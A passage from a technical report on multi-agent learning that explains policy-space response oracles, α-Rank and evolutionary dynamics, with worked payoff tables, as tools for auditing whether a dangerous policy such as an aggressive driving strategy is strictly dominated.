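Adding Yield to the table reversed the conclusion about Force, but more simulations with Left, Right and Force would not have revealed Yield. Somebody had to think of it or train it. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) automate the training. The algorithm solves the current table, trains a new policy to earn as much as it can against the solution, adds that policy to the table and repeats. In this literature, an oracle is any procedure that takes the opponents' strategies and returns a good response to them.

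### The loop

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the algorithm. It begins with one policy per player, which picks its actions at random, and each round has four steps:

1. Run the simulator on every profile that has no payoff yet, and fill in the table.
2. Compute a target from the table, meaning a mixed strategy for every player. The rule for doing this is called the meta-strategy solver.
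3. For each player, train a new policy by reinforcement learning. Before every episode, draw the opponents' policies from the target and hold them fixed. The learner then faces an ordinary single-agent problem, so any standard algorithm will do.
4. Add the new policies to the table and go back to step 1.

The loop ends when training stops finding improvements or, more often in large games, when the budget runs out.

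*Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traces PSRO to the double oracle algorithm, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum published in 2003 for planning routes against an adversary who controlled the costs. Both sides had far too many strategies to list. Double oracle computes the exact equilibrium of a small payoff table, expands the table with each player's exact best response to that equilibrium, and repeats until neither player has a better response anywhere in the full game. The table's equilibrium is then also an equilibrium of the full game. PSRO instead estimates the payoffs by simulation and approximates the best responses with reinforcement learning, and its target need not be an equilibrium.

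Earlier work had come close to policy-space response oracles. In 2009, Schvartzman and Wellman combined empirical games with an older form of reinforcement learning. Researchers who evolved competing populations of programs had also kept archives of past opponents so that later generations could still beat them.

In a finite game, double oracle always reaches an equilibrium, but it may have to add every strategy first. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, it must add all three moves because the only equilibrium uses all of them. Zhang and Sandholm proved in 2024 that the number of rounds double oracle needs grows exponentially in some sequential games.

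### Two rounds by hand

*Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Wang, Ma and Wellman, 2022) uses a small zero-sum game. The entries are the row player's payoffs, and the column player loses whatever the row player wins.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.1 | −3 |
| B | 0.1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 3 | −2 | 0 |

Both players start with only A. Against A, B earns 0.1 and C earns 3, so the oracle adds C. In the table with A and C, C does better than A against either strategy, so the equilibrium is for both players to use C. The best response to C in the full game is B, which earns 2. Once the oracle adds B, the equilibrium is for both players to use B. No strategy earns more than 0 against B, so the search stops.

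Suppose C is the dangerous strategy. It entered the table as a best response to A, so it isn't strictly dominated. But B strictly dominates A, and once we delete A for both players, B earns more than C against every remaining strategy, so C does not survive iterated elimination. The oracle produced C only because the search began with A, which no self-interested player would choose. This will be common, because PSRO usually begins with a policy that acts at random, and a dangerous policy from an early round may be good only at exploiting weak opponents.

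An analyst who had to stop after one round would have reported that both players using C is an equilibrium, with zero regret in the table. But in the full game, each player could gain 2 by switching to B.

### Choosing what to train against

Much of the research on PSRO concerns step 2. Lanctot and colleagues point out that several older algorithms are the same loop with different targets. The loop is double oracle when the target is a Nash equilibrium in a two-player game, iterated best response when the target is the opponent's latest finished policy, and fictitious play when the target is an equal mixture of all the opponent's past policies.

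Training against only the latest policy works poorly when strategies beat one another in a cycle. On the road with four policies, the best response to Yield is Force, and the best response to Force is Yield. A search that starts from Yield and trains only against the latest policy will alternate between these two and never find Left or Right.

An equal mixture keeps past opponents in play but changes slowly as strategies are added. In the three-strategy game, after C enters, the mixture is half A and half C. C earns 1.5 against it and B only 1.05, so the oracle trains C a second time. The extra copy shifts the mixture to one third A and two thirds C. B now earns about 1.37 and C earns 1, so the oracle adds B. If the analyst had discarded the duplicate to save space, the mixture would have stayed at half A and half C, and the search would never have found B.

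Nash targets react faster, but policies trained against them can overfit. Lanctot and colleagues give two reasons. In games with several equilibria, the new policies adapt to whichever one the solver returned. Even in zero-sum games, a policy trained only against equilibrium opponents is never trained against any others. For example, if the target is a car that always keeps left, the learner never meets a car that keeps right during training, so its behaviour when it does meet one is arbitrary.

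Their remedy starts from replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary biology in which strategies that do better than average become more common:

$$\frac{dx_k}{dt} = x_k\big[(\mathbf{A}\mathbf{y})_k - \mathbf{x}^{\top}\mathbf{A}\mathbf{y}\big].$$

Here $x_k$ is the probability of the player's policy $k$, $\mathbf{y}$ is the opponent's mixture and $\mathbf{A}$ is the payoff table. The first term in the bracket is the expected payoff of policy $k$, and the second is the player's average payoff. In *projected* replicator dynamics, whenever a probability falls below a small floor, the algorithm replaces the mixture with the nearest one whose probabilities are all at least the floor. Every policy in the table therefore keeps some weight, and the learner trains against all of them.

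The floor also matters for weak dominance. An exact best response to "always Left" could be weakly dominated by a policy that does equally well against Left and better against Right. This can't happen within the table if the target gives every opponent in it positive probability, because the dominating policy would earn more on average and the first policy wouldn't be a best response. A policy that does equally well against every opponent in the table could still weakly dominate the best response by doing better against opponents outside it.

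A further option is to train against the mixture that holds up best against the full game. For a table with policies $X$, the minimum-regret profile is the mixed profile over $X$ from which players would gain the least by deviating to any strategy at all, including ones outside the table. The gain that remains, averaged over the players, is the population exploitability that Zhang and colleagues use to measure coverage:

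$$\text{PE}(X) = \min_{\sigma \in \Delta(X)} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{s_i \in S_i} \big[ u_i(s_i, \sigma_{-i}) - u_i(\sigma) \big].$$

The maximum runs over the full game's strategies $S_i$, so population exploitability is zero exactly when the table contains the strategies needed to form some equilibrium of the full game. Adding a policy to the table can't raise population exploitability, because it only adds mixtures to choose from. The variant Anytime PSRO uses the minimum-regret profile as its target in two-player zero-sum games. The profile is hard to compute in other games.

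Wang and colleagues found that earlier studies had often scored each method by the regret of its own target, which can make comparisons misleading. In the three-strategy game, for example, double oracle and fictitious play both hold A and C after one round. Double oracle's target, both players using C, has a regret of 2 per player, while fictitious play's equal mixture has a regret of 1.5. Fictitious play therefore looks better, although both methods have found the same strategies. Wang and colleagues recommend scoring every table with the same solver, ideally one whose solution is close to the minimum-regret profile.

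### What a trained response says about dominance

PSRO was built to find equilibria, but its oracle also yields evidence about dominance. Suppose training against a mixture of opponents $q$ produces a policy $d$ that earns within $\epsilon$ of the best possible payoff against $q$. Let $x$ be the mixture of other strategies that achieves $d$'s dominance margin $M(d)$ in the full game. Since $x$ leads $d$ by at least $M(d)$ against every opponent choice, it leads by at least that much on average against $q$. But nothing leads $d$ by more than $\epsilon$ against $q$, so

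$$M(d) \;\le\; u_i(x, q) - u_i(d, q) \;\le\; \epsilon.$$

If the response is exact, $\epsilon$ is zero and $d$ is not strictly dominated, whatever policies anyone trains later. If it is approximate, $d$ may be dominated, but by no more than $\epsilon$. The argument holds for any $q$, equilibrium or not, so it applies to every target described above. However, $d$ can still be weakly dominated, as in the variant where Force earns 1 against itself.

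So when the oracle produces a dangerous policy, that is evidence against the claim that the policy is a mistake more training would remove. The strength of this evidence depends on $\epsilon$, which can't be read from a training curve. If a second policy trained against the same $q$ earns 0.3 more, then $\epsilon$ is at least 0.3. Failing to find a better policy in ten more attempts doesn't show that $\epsilon$ is zero. A firm upper bound requires other information, such as a cap on what any policy could earn against $q$.

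The analyst should also check what the oracle was maximising. Many PSRO variants maximise payoff plus $\lambda$ times a diversity score, which rewards behaving differently from the policies already in the table. If the score can vary by at most $D$, even a perfect optimiser may give up as much as $\lambda D$ of payoff to raise it, so the bound on the dominance margin loosens to $\lambda D$. If a dangerous policy appears only with a large diversity bonus, the oracle could have chosen it because it was unusual rather than because it had a high payoff.

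Failing to find a dangerous policy after many rounds is much weaker evidence than finding one. Each round trains one response per player against one mixture, so a policy that is the best reply to some other mixture will not appear unless the search happens to come near that mixture.

### Where the search goes wrong

In the road game with Left, Right, Force and Yield, the strategies PSRO finds can depend on where it starts. If both cars begin with Left, no strategy earns more than 4 against Left, so an exact oracle finds no improvement and PSRO stops without adding a strategy. It has found an equilibrium of the full game, but the analyst never sees Force.

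If both cars begin with Yield, the oracle first adds Force. The table with Yield and Force has three equilibria. In two of them, one car uses Force and the other yields. If the solver returns one of those, the search stops because neither car can gain by switching, and the final answer includes Force, the dangerous policy. In the third, both cars use Force three quarters of the time and Yield one quarter, earning 1.125 each. Left and Right earn 1.25 against that mixture, so the oracle adds one of them, say Left. In the new table, the only symmetric equilibrium has both cars using Left, so a search restricted to symmetric equilibria ends there, with no weight on Force.

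All three runs used exact payoffs and exact best responses. An auditor therefore has to repeat the search with different starting policies and solvers, and keep every policy that any run produced. Including the suspect policy in the starting table also helps, because the first round then trains a reply to it. On this road the reply to Force is Yield, and Force is the best choice only against Yield.

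Weak oracles cause another kind of trouble. Bighashdel and colleagues note that the regret of the table's equilibrium, measured in the full game, can keep rising until the last round of a search. The example payoffs below, for the row player of a symmetric game, show how a weak oracle can cause this:

| | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
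| Three | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Four | 4 | 6 | 8 | 4 |

Four strictly dominates every other strategy, so an exact oracle starting from One would add it immediately. But suppose that training finds only modest improvements, and adds Two, then Three, then Four. When the table contains only One, a player could gain 3 by switching to Four. After Two is added, both players play Two in equilibrium, and the possible gain rises to 4. After Three is added, the possible gain is 5. It falls to 0 only when Four is added.

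Regret rises just before the search succeeds, so someone watching it might conclude that the search was failing. Population exploitability stays at 3 until the search adds Four, because both players using One remains the least exploitable profile. The analyst usually can't observe either number, though, and regret measured against the table alone is 0 at every stage.

The game also shows that the bound on dominance can't be improved. Against One, Two earns 2, which is 2 less than the best response earns, and Four dominates Two by exactly 2. A weak oracle can thus add a strictly dominated policy to the table, and if that policy were dangerous, its appearance there would be misleading.

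When researchers can't compute the exact best response, they often collect every policy from all their runs and measure regret against that pool. Wang and colleagues tested this in a game where they could compute true regret, and found that profiles from fictitious play with high true regret had low regret against the pool. The error also varied enough between methods to rank them in the wrong order. Bighashdel and colleagues cite a more accurate term from Oliehoek and co-authors, who call a profile that passes such a limited test a resource-bounded equilibrium, meaning that nobody using the available resources refuted the claim that it is an equilibrium.

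### Cheaper and better-directed searches

A search can fail because it takes too much computation to run for long. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-Free PSRO*, found that most of the time goes into filling in the payoff table rather than training. If $N$ players each go from $M-1$ policies to $M$, the table gains $M^N - (M-1)^N$ new profiles. With four players, ten policies each and 1,000 simulations per profile, a single round needs about 3.4 million simulations, while training one best response usually takes around 10,000.

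Their method skips this step. It adjusts the target using results that training produces anyway, and it keeps only a limited number of policies, discarding a weak one whenever it adds a new one. Ordinary PSRO took 1.81 times as long as the new method in two-player Goofspiel (a card game of simultaneous bids), 2.58 times as long in Leduc poker and 6.23 times as long in three-player Goofspiel. The new method also did better on the study's performance measures.

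The saving has two drawbacks for a dominance test. The method leaves what Liu and colleagues call a "sketchy" table, whose entries mix results from different stages of a policy's training. The window may also discard a policy the test needs, since a weak opponent like Yield, which earns nothing against itself, can be the reason a dangerous policy is undominated. The method makes more sense as a quick way to find candidates, which the analyst then saves and simulates properly.

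Standard PSRO runs separate training episodes for each player. In *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026) instead record one set of episodes in which everyone plays the target mixture, and train every player's response on it. With two players, this halves the number of training episodes.

The simplest version worked in Kuhn poker, where the recordings cover nearly every situation, but stalled in Leduc poker, a larger game. The recordings cover only what the current policies do, so they contain little information about behaviour that none of them exhibits. This is a serious flaw for an auditor, because a new dangerous policy is likely to consist of such behaviour. A cautious version, which falls back on the existing mixture where data are scarce, has the same problem.

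In the version that worked best, each player follows the response it is currently learning with probability $\delta$, and the target mixture otherwise. With $\delta = 0.5$, it came close to standard PSRO's accuracy in Leduc poker with half the episodes. Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek prove that in two-player zero-sum games, if each response is within $\epsilon$ of the best against the altered mixture, the final result is an $(\epsilon + 2R\delta)$-Nash equilibrium, where $R$ is the range of payoffs. At $\delta = 0.5$ the second term equals $R$, so the guarantee does not rule out a player gaining the entire payoff range by switching, and the only support for that setting is experimental. The bound on dominance does not depend on $\delta$, because each response is still within $\epsilon$ of the best against some mixture of opponents, which limits its dominance margin to at most $\epsilon$.

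A different approach is to choose more carefully which strategies to add. In Global PSRO, Zhang and colleagues train responses to a set of mixtures in each round, some chosen at random. For each candidate response, they estimate the population exploitability after adding it to the table. They keep the candidate with the lowest estimate, along with the opponent policy trained to exploit the resulting table. A single neural network that takes the mixture as an input represents all the candidates, which makes it practical to train so many.

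In Goofspiel with 13 cards, after 153.6 million steps of play, estimated population exploitability was 0.046 for Global PSRO and 0.193 for PSRO with Nash targets. The best competing method reached 0.132. In Kuhn poker, a tiny game, Nash targets did as well or slightly better. For a safety audit, training against many mixtures is probably more useful than the lower exploitability, because each extra mixture is another belief under which a dangerous policy might be the best response. The rule for keeping candidates could discard such a policy, since it drops responses that don't help approximate an equilibrium, so an auditor should save every response.

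Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2026), in *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, change the form of the empirical game to a tree of moves, which preserves who knew what at each decision. This allows them to target a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which is stricter than a Nash equilibrium. It requires players to act sensibly, given their beliefs about what has happened so far, at every point where they could have to decide, including points that normal play never reaches.

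The distinction matters for threats. "Let me through or I'll ram you" can be part of a Nash equilibrium if the other car always gives way, because the driver never has to carry out the threat. The stricter rule allows the threat only if ramming would be in the driver's interest once the other driver refused. In a version of Goofspiel with hidden moves, targets that met the stricter rule mostly led to lower regret than Nash targets. In a bargaining game, neither kind was clearly better. Konicki and colleagues suggest that the bargaining trees contained little hidden information, so the beliefs made little difference.

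Language models have also begun to write the solvers. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and the best-scoring versions are kept. AlphaEvolve rewrote the rules that choose PSRO's targets, and the resulting programs were scored on four small games. The final solver combined several techniques on elaborate schedules. The researchers removed its parts one at a time and found that most contributed little on new games.

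They then built a simpler solver from the parts that remained. It subtracts the average payoff of all the policies in the table from each policy's payoff, adds up the differences over many steps, and plays policies in proportion to their positive totals. Both solvers ranked in the top three on all 18 games and had the lowest exploitability on 12. These tests used exact payoffs and exact best responses, in games small enough for a computer to search completely, and the solvers came from a single run of AlphaEvolve. The results are evidence that better targets exist, but the tests didn't cover the weak oracles that cause problems for searches in large environments.

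### A search aimed at dominance itself

All of these methods look for equilibria, so any evidence they give about one suspect policy is a by-product. A more direct search could extend the contest behind the dominance margin, in which a challenger tries to outperform the suspect $d$ against every opponent and a defender picks opponents that favour $d$. Both sides could train new policies as well as use those already in the table.

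For a challenger policy $c$ and an opponent policy $o$, let

$$A(c, o) = u_i(c, o) - u_i(d, o)$$

be the challenger's lead over the suspect. The contest over this lead is zero-sum, so double oracle applies:

1. Start with a few challengers and a few opponents, and fill in a table of leads.
2. Solve the table. This gives a mixture $x$ of challengers and a mixture $q$ of opponents.
3. Train a new challenger against $q$. What the suspect earns against $q$ is a constant, so the reward is simply the challenger's own payoff.
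4. Train a new opponent. Run each episode twice, once with the suspect and once with a challenger drawn from $x$, and reward the opponent with the suspect's score minus the challenger's. The opponent isn't told which of the two it is facing.
5. Add both policies and repeat.

At every stage the true margin lies between two numbers:

$$\min_{o}\, A(x, o) \;\le\; M(d) \;\le\; \max_{c}\, A(c, q).$$

To test Force in the four-policy road game, the search can start with Left as the only challenger and the only opponent. Left's lead over Force is then 3. The defender's side adds Right as an opponent, against which Left trails Force by 1 (Yield would do equally well). The challenger's side responds by adding Right. Both sides now choose Left or Right with equal probability, and the value of the contest is 1. Against this mixed challenger, the most favorable opponent for Force is Yield, where Force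 leads by 1. Once Yield is added, no challenger can close that gap, and the search ends at −1. Force is therefore undominated, and the search has also found Yield, the opponent that justifies playing it. If no car could yield, the last addition would have been Force as an opponent, and the value would have settled at 0.5, meaning that Force was dominated.

This report derives the contest from the minimax argument, not from the PSRO papers above, though an equivalent may exist elsewhere in the literature. Anytime PSRO is the closest of the methods that Liu and colleagues review. It also adjusts a mixture while an unrestricted opponent trains against it, but it looks for the mixture that is hardest to exploit in the original game, and its payoff does not include a suspect policy.

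The contest is zero-sum even when the underlying game isn't, as in driving, trading and negotiation, because it uses only one player's payoffs. Zhang and colleagues limit Global PSRO to two-player zero-sum games because population exploitability is much harder to compute in other games. The contest avoids that difficulty, so Global PSRO and Anytime PSRO could both be used on it. If the original game has several opponents, the defender's side trains them as a team that can coordinate, which corresponds to allowing correlated beliefs.

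Weak oracles limit this search as well. Each new opponent that favours the suspect conclusively refutes one proposed dominating mixture, and each new challenger that beats the suspect refutes one belief that might have justified it. But the final verdict depends on a search that found nothing. Calling the suspect dominated means claiming that no opponent exists against whom it keeps up with $x$, and calling it undominated means claiming that no challenger beats it against $q$.

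Real policy spaces also contain near-copies. A challenger can imitate the suspect with some trivial difference, so the value of the contest can hardly fall below zero. An undominated suspect will usually give a value close to zero. Sampling error makes it hard to distinguish from a slightly dominated one, so dominance is clear only when the value is well above zero.

The most serious difficulty comes from opponents that can recognise the suspect. For example, a car could watch how the other one approaches, give way if it drives exactly like Force, and block the road otherwise. Against this car, Force does better than any strategy the car can tell apart from it. Nobody has a reason to build such a car, but dominance is defined over everything the opponents *can* play, so this car still counts. In games with many moves, the defender's side can often train such an opponent, and almost no strategy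 will then turn out to be dominated in the contest.

The analyst can respond by limiting the defender's side to opponents that also serve their own interests, for example by reducing an opponent's reward when its own payoff falls too far below the best it could earn against some mixture of plausible policies. The test then resembles a second round of elimination, in which the suspect must do well against opponents that also avoid dominated strategies. A car that merely yields would pass, since yielding is the best reply to Force. The car that blocks everyone except Force would pass only if it met Force often enough to make up for its losses against everyone else.

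## What does α-Rank reveal about a dangerous strategy?

Force is undominated once other cars may yield, but that doesn't show whether cars would ever come to use it. To address that question, α-Rank takes a finished payoff table, models how populations evolve when players copy whatever earns more, and ranks strategies by how much time the populations spend on them. Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *α-Rank* as a way to rank trained agents without computing a Nash equilibrium or choosing among several.

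### Mutants and takeovers

α-Rank replaces each player in the table with a population of $m$ individuals. Most of the time everyone in a population uses the same strategy, so the state of the system is a pure profile, such as Left in the first population and Force in the second. Sometimes an individual mutates, switching to another strategy at random. These mutations are so rare that the mutant's strategy either takes over its population or dies out before another mutant appears in any population.

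Copying decides which of the two happens. The model repeatedly draws two individuals from the population, and one using $\tau$ copies one using $\sigma$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{\alpha (u_i(\tau, s_{-i}) - u_i(\sigma, s_{-i}))}}.$$

The parameter $\alpha$ is the strength of selection. At $\alpha = 0$ copying is a coin toss, and at large $\alpha$ individuals almost always copy the better earner. Following a mutant's strategy from one individual to all $m$ gives the probability that the system moves from profile $s$ to profile $s'$, where only player $i$'s strategy differs:

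$$C_{s,s'} = \eta \, \frac{1 - e^{-\alpha \Delta}}{1 - e^{-m \alpha \Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = u_i(s') - u_i(s), \qquad \eta = \frac{1}{\sum_k (|S_k| - 1)}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the probability that this particular mutation occurs, and the fraction is the probability that the mutant takes over. If $\Delta = 0$, the fraction is $1/m$. With 50 individuals and $\alpha = 0.1$, a mutant that earns 1 more than the others has a 9.6% chance of taking over. The chance is 2% if it earns the same and 0.07% if it earns 1 less. At $\alpha = 5$, the chance is 99.3% if it earns 1 more and practically zero if it earns 1 less.

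Since every takeover has some chance of happening, the system can get from any profile to any other. It therefore has a unique stationary distribution $\pi$, which satisfies $\pi^\top C = \pi^\top$ and gives the long-run share of time spent in each profile. A profile's mass is its share, and a strategy's mass is the total over the profiles in which a given player uses it. At any finite $\alpha$, every profile has positive mass, even if its strategies do badly, so a positive mass for Force is no evidence about whether Force is dominated. How that mass changes as $\alpha$ grows is more informative.

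### Where better replies lead

At very large $\alpha$, populations almost never switch to a strategy that earns them less. Omidshafiei and colleagues represent the remaining moves in a response graph. It has one node for each pure profile, and an arrow from one profile to another when a single player changes strategy and earns at least as much. A random walk along the arrows eventually enters a sink component, a group of profiles that can all reach one another and that no arrow leaves. Omidshafiei and colleagues call the random walk inside such a component a Markov–Conley chain. When a sink component holds a single profile, that profile is a pure Nash equilibrium.

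The original narrow road has two sink components, both cars on Left and both on Right. In the limit, each gets half the mass and Force gets none. The coin-toss equilibrium doesn't appear either, because a population never settles on a mixture.

When there are several sink components, the populations move between them only through occasional mistakes, so the ranking depends on how the analyst models mistakes. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues, 2019) describes two methods. One raises $\alpha$ until the masses stop changing. The other sets $\alpha$ to infinity and then gives every move that lowers the payoff the same tiny probability.

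These methods can give a dangerous strategy different masses. The road with Yield has four sink components: both cars on Left, both on Right, and the two profiles in which one car uses Force and the other yields. Leaving Left–Left requires some population to accept a loss of at least 2, while leaving Force–Yield requires the yielding population to accept a loss of only 0.5, by switching to Left or Right. Under the first method, larger losses are far less likely, so the populations leave Force–Yield much more often than Left–Left, and Force's mass falls to zero. Under the second method, the size of the loss doesn't matter, so each of the four components gets a quarter of the mass, and half the time one of the two cars uses Force. An auditor should therefore list the sink components rather than rely on the masses alone.

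$\alpha$-Rank also has a single-population version for symmetric two-player games, which compares what two strategies earn when they meet each other. This makes sense in chess, where one side's win is the other's loss. It fails on the original road, because two different policies always earn the same as each other when they meet. Left and Force both earn 1, as do Right and Force, while Left and Right both earn 0. Every mutant is then neutral, and Force gets a third of the mass at every $\alpha$, although the coin toss strictly dominates it. For driving, trading or negotiation, the analyst should use one population per player.

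### Fifty-six versions of a chess program

Omidshafiei and colleagues used the one-population version of α-Rank to rank 56 AlphaZero checkpoints from a single chess training run, with win rates as payoffs. The final checkpoint came first with a mass of 0.39, and one from 93.9% of the way through training came second with 0.22. More training didn't always mean a higher rank. The checkpoint from 86.4% came fifth, ahead of those from 88.8%, 90.3% and 93.3%.

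They also recomputed the ranking at successive stages of training, using only the checkpoints that existed at each stage. Some older checkpoints lost all their mass and later regained it, sometimes more than once. A dangerous policy with no mass today could also regain mass when someone adds new opponents to the table.

A second dataset covered ten agents trained to play simulated football. Six of them kept some mass, and the payoffs contained many cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Cycles like these allow a dominated strategy to keep mass.

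### A dominated strategy with mass

The example game is rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, plus a flawed copy of Rock. Opponents get the same payoffs against the copy as against Rock, but the copy earns 0.1 less than Rock against every strategy, so Rock strictly dominates it. The table gives the row player's payoffs, each strategy's mass under two-population α-Rank at infinite $\alpha$, and its probability in the game's only Nash equilibrium.

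| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Copy | α-Rank mass | Nash probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 29.3% | 1/3 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 36.4% | 1/3 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 22.7% | 1/3 |
| Copy | −0.1 | −1.1 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 11.6% | 0 |

To see how the copy gets its mass, suppose the first population uses Paper and the second uses Scissors. The first population earns −1. A mutant using the copy earns 0.9, so it takes over. Rock would earn 1, but no Rock player is present to compete with the copy.

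Four moves now improve the mover's payoff. The first population can switch from the copy to Rock and gain 0.1. The second population, which earns −1 with Scissors, can switch to Paper, Rock or the copy. At infinite $\alpha$ the four moves are equally likely, so three times out of four the second population moves first and the first population keeps the copy for longer. If the second population moves to the copy, both are using a strictly dominated strategy. From there, better replies lead to every other profile and back, so all 16 profiles belong to one sink component. Setting the flow into each profile equal to the flow out of it gives the masses.

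Any penalty below 1 gives the same masses, because it leaves the order of the payoffs in each column unchanged. The copy loses all its mass only when the penalty exceeds 2, which makes it the worst choice against every strategy. If the copy were a dangerous policy, an auditor would be wrong to take its mass of 11.6% as a sign that self-interest supports it.

A strictly dominated strategy can't be part of a single-profile sink component, though. Whatever pure strategies the opponents use, some strategy in the dominating mixture earns more, so an arrow always leads away from the profile. With one population per player, a dangerous strategy in a single-profile component is therefore the best policy in the table against the other players' strategies in that profile. Adding policies for the other players can't make it strictly dominated, but adding a policy for the same player could, if the new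 policy earned more against everything the others can play. A strategy in a larger component may or may not be dominated, and the analyst needs the linear program to find out.

### An undominated strategy with no mass

α-Rank can also give no mass to an undominated strategy. In the variant of the original road where Force earns 3 against either Left or Right, Force is undominated and belongs to an equilibrium. But the only sink components are still Left–Left and Right–Right, so Force gets no mass in the limit. Each population in the model faces opponents who all use the same strategy, and whichever strategy that is, some other policy earns more against it than Force does.

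This variant has the same response graph as the original road game. Against Left, the strategies rank Left, Force, Right from best to worst in both games. Against Right, they rank Right, Force, Left, and against Force, Left and Right tie for first. As *The graph structure of two-player games* (2022) points out, games with the same preference orders have the same response graph, whatever their payoffs. Yet Force is strictly dominated in one of these games and undominated in the other, so no method that uses only the response graph can distinguish the two games.

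The graph reveals dominance by a single strategy. In the rock-paper-scissors example, every arrow between Rock and its copy points to Rock. Dominance by a mixture depends on the sizes of the payoffs, which the graph discards. Omidshafiei and colleagues illustrate this loss with a version of rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes, where the equilibrium probabilities are 1/16, 5/8 and 5/16, but α-Rank gives each strategy one third. *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* (2025) describes a graph in which each arrow is weighted by the difference in payoff, which would keep some of the missing information.

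### Dynamics that eliminate dominated strategies

Replicator dynamics, which Lanctot and colleagues adapted to choose PSRO's training targets, describe very large populations, where many strategies can be present at once. If $x_k$ is the share of population $i$ using strategy $k$, then $\ln x_k$ changes at a rate equal to $k$'s current payoff, $u_i(k, \cdot)$, minus the population's average payoff.

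Suppose a mixture $\sigma$ dominates $d$ by a margin of $M > 0$, and every strategy is present at the start. Comparing the growth of $d$ with that of the mixture removes the average payoff:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\Big[\ln x_d - \sum_k \sigma(k) \ln x_k\Big] = u_i(d, \cdot) - \sum_k \sigma(k)\, u_i(k, \cdot) \le -M.$$

Because no share exceeds 1, integrating gives $x_d(t) \le c\,e^{-Mt}$, where the constant $c$ depends only on the starting shares. The dominated strategy therefore dies out even if the other shares never converge. On the original road, starting from equal shares, Force's share at time $t$ is below $e^{-0.5t}$. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the ratio of the copy's share to Rock's is proportional to $e^{-0.1t}$.

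So replicator dynamics eliminate the copy, while α-Rank gives it 11.6% of the mass. The results differ because Rock is always present in the replicator model, whereas in α-Rank the copy can take over while Rock is absent. If Rock is missing at the start, replicator dynamics never introduce it, and this argument no longer rules out the copy.

This also explains an apparent conflict with theorems that connect the two models. *The Replicator Dynamic, Chain Components and the Response Graph* (2022) proves that replicator dynamics always have sink chain components, which are sets of states that small disturbances can't lead out of. Omidshafiei and colleagues proved that every stable sink chain component contains at least one of the response graph's sink components. For zero-sum games, *The Attractor of the Replicator Dynamic in Zero-Sum Games* (2023) proves that the graph has a single sink component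 and that every attracting set contains all of that component's profiles. An attracting set has to attract play from every nearby starting point, including those where Rock is missing, so it can contain profiles that use the copy even though the copy dies out whenever Rock is present.

*Evolutionary Selection against Dominated Strategies* (Hofbauer and Weibull, 1996) showed that a process eliminates every strictly dominated strategy if, and essentially only if, it has a property the paper calls convex monotonicity. This property requires that whenever a mixture earns more than a pure strategy, the strategies in the mixture grow faster on average than the pure strategy.

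### Learning that keeps dominated strategies

Many plausible learning processes lack that property. *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sandholm, 2011) considers all processes that meet four conditions: small changes in payoffs or behaviour cause only small changes in how people switch strategies; strategies' growth is positively correlated with their payoffs; the population stops changing only at Nash equilibria; and if an unused strategy is the best available, somebody starts using it. For every such process, there is a game in which a strictly dominated strategy survives from most starting points.

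Hofbauer and Sandholm also use a flawed copy, a "feeble twin" of Scissors that scores $d$ less than Scissors against every strategy. They add it to a version of rock-paper-scissors where a loss subtracts more points than a win adds, and where these processes can cycle forever instead of settling at the equilibrium. Whenever Scissors does well, so does its twin, and players whose current strategy is doing badly switch to either one.

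They then simulated this with 1 for a win and −2 for a loss. Under the Smith dynamic, each person compares their payoff with that of a randomly chosen strategy and switches with probability proportional to the gain. The twin kept returning to at least 10% of the population for penalties up to 0.31, and to at least 1% for penalties up to 0.66. When people compared strategies with the population average instead, the limits were 0.14 and 0.22.

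The results for replicator dynamics are also fragile. When Hofbauer and Sandholm combined 90% replicator dynamics with 10% Smith dynamic in a game where a loss had a payoff of −1.1, a slightly inferior twin strategy survived. *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* (Mertikopoulos and Viossat, 2022) showed that even pure imitation can preserve dominated strategies. This can happen if people who meet several others choose whom to imitate in a way that favours rare strategies. A dominated strategy then becomes less common until the advantage of being rare makes up for its lower payoff.

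Strictly dominated strategies can survive in Hofbauer and Sandholm's games only if play never converges. The processes they study can come to rest only at a Nash equilibrium, which never includes a strictly dominated strategy. An analyst who sees a dangerous policy persist in training should therefore check whether the other agents are still cycling before concluding that the policy serves the interest of the agent using it.

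It isn't obvious which of these models best describes neural network training. Wellman and colleagues describe formal links that researchers found between replicator dynamics and basic reinforcement-learning algorithms, including Q-learning. But training that explores behaviours no agent currently uses also resembles the processes in which dominated strategies survive.

Learning can also be too slow for the long run to matter. Wu and colleagues found that standard algorithms learn slowly in a game they call "diamond in the rough". Two players each have $K$ actions. The first player's action 2 beats action 1 whatever the other does. The second player's action 2 beats its action 1 only after the first player drops action 1. This pattern continues up to action $K$, which is best for both when they play it together. The response graph has a single sink component, the profile in which both play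 $K$, so α-Rank gives that profile all the mass in the limit.

Wu and colleagues studied a broad family of learning algorithms on this game, with a large penalty for moving up too soon. Even with perfect information about current payoffs, one of the players has at least a one-in-four chance of giving action $K$ no probability for the first $3^{K-2}$ rounds. With 20 actions, that is about 387 million rounds. A dangerous action in the middle of the sequence would have no mass in the limit but could still be in use throughout training.

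### How many episodes α-Rank needs

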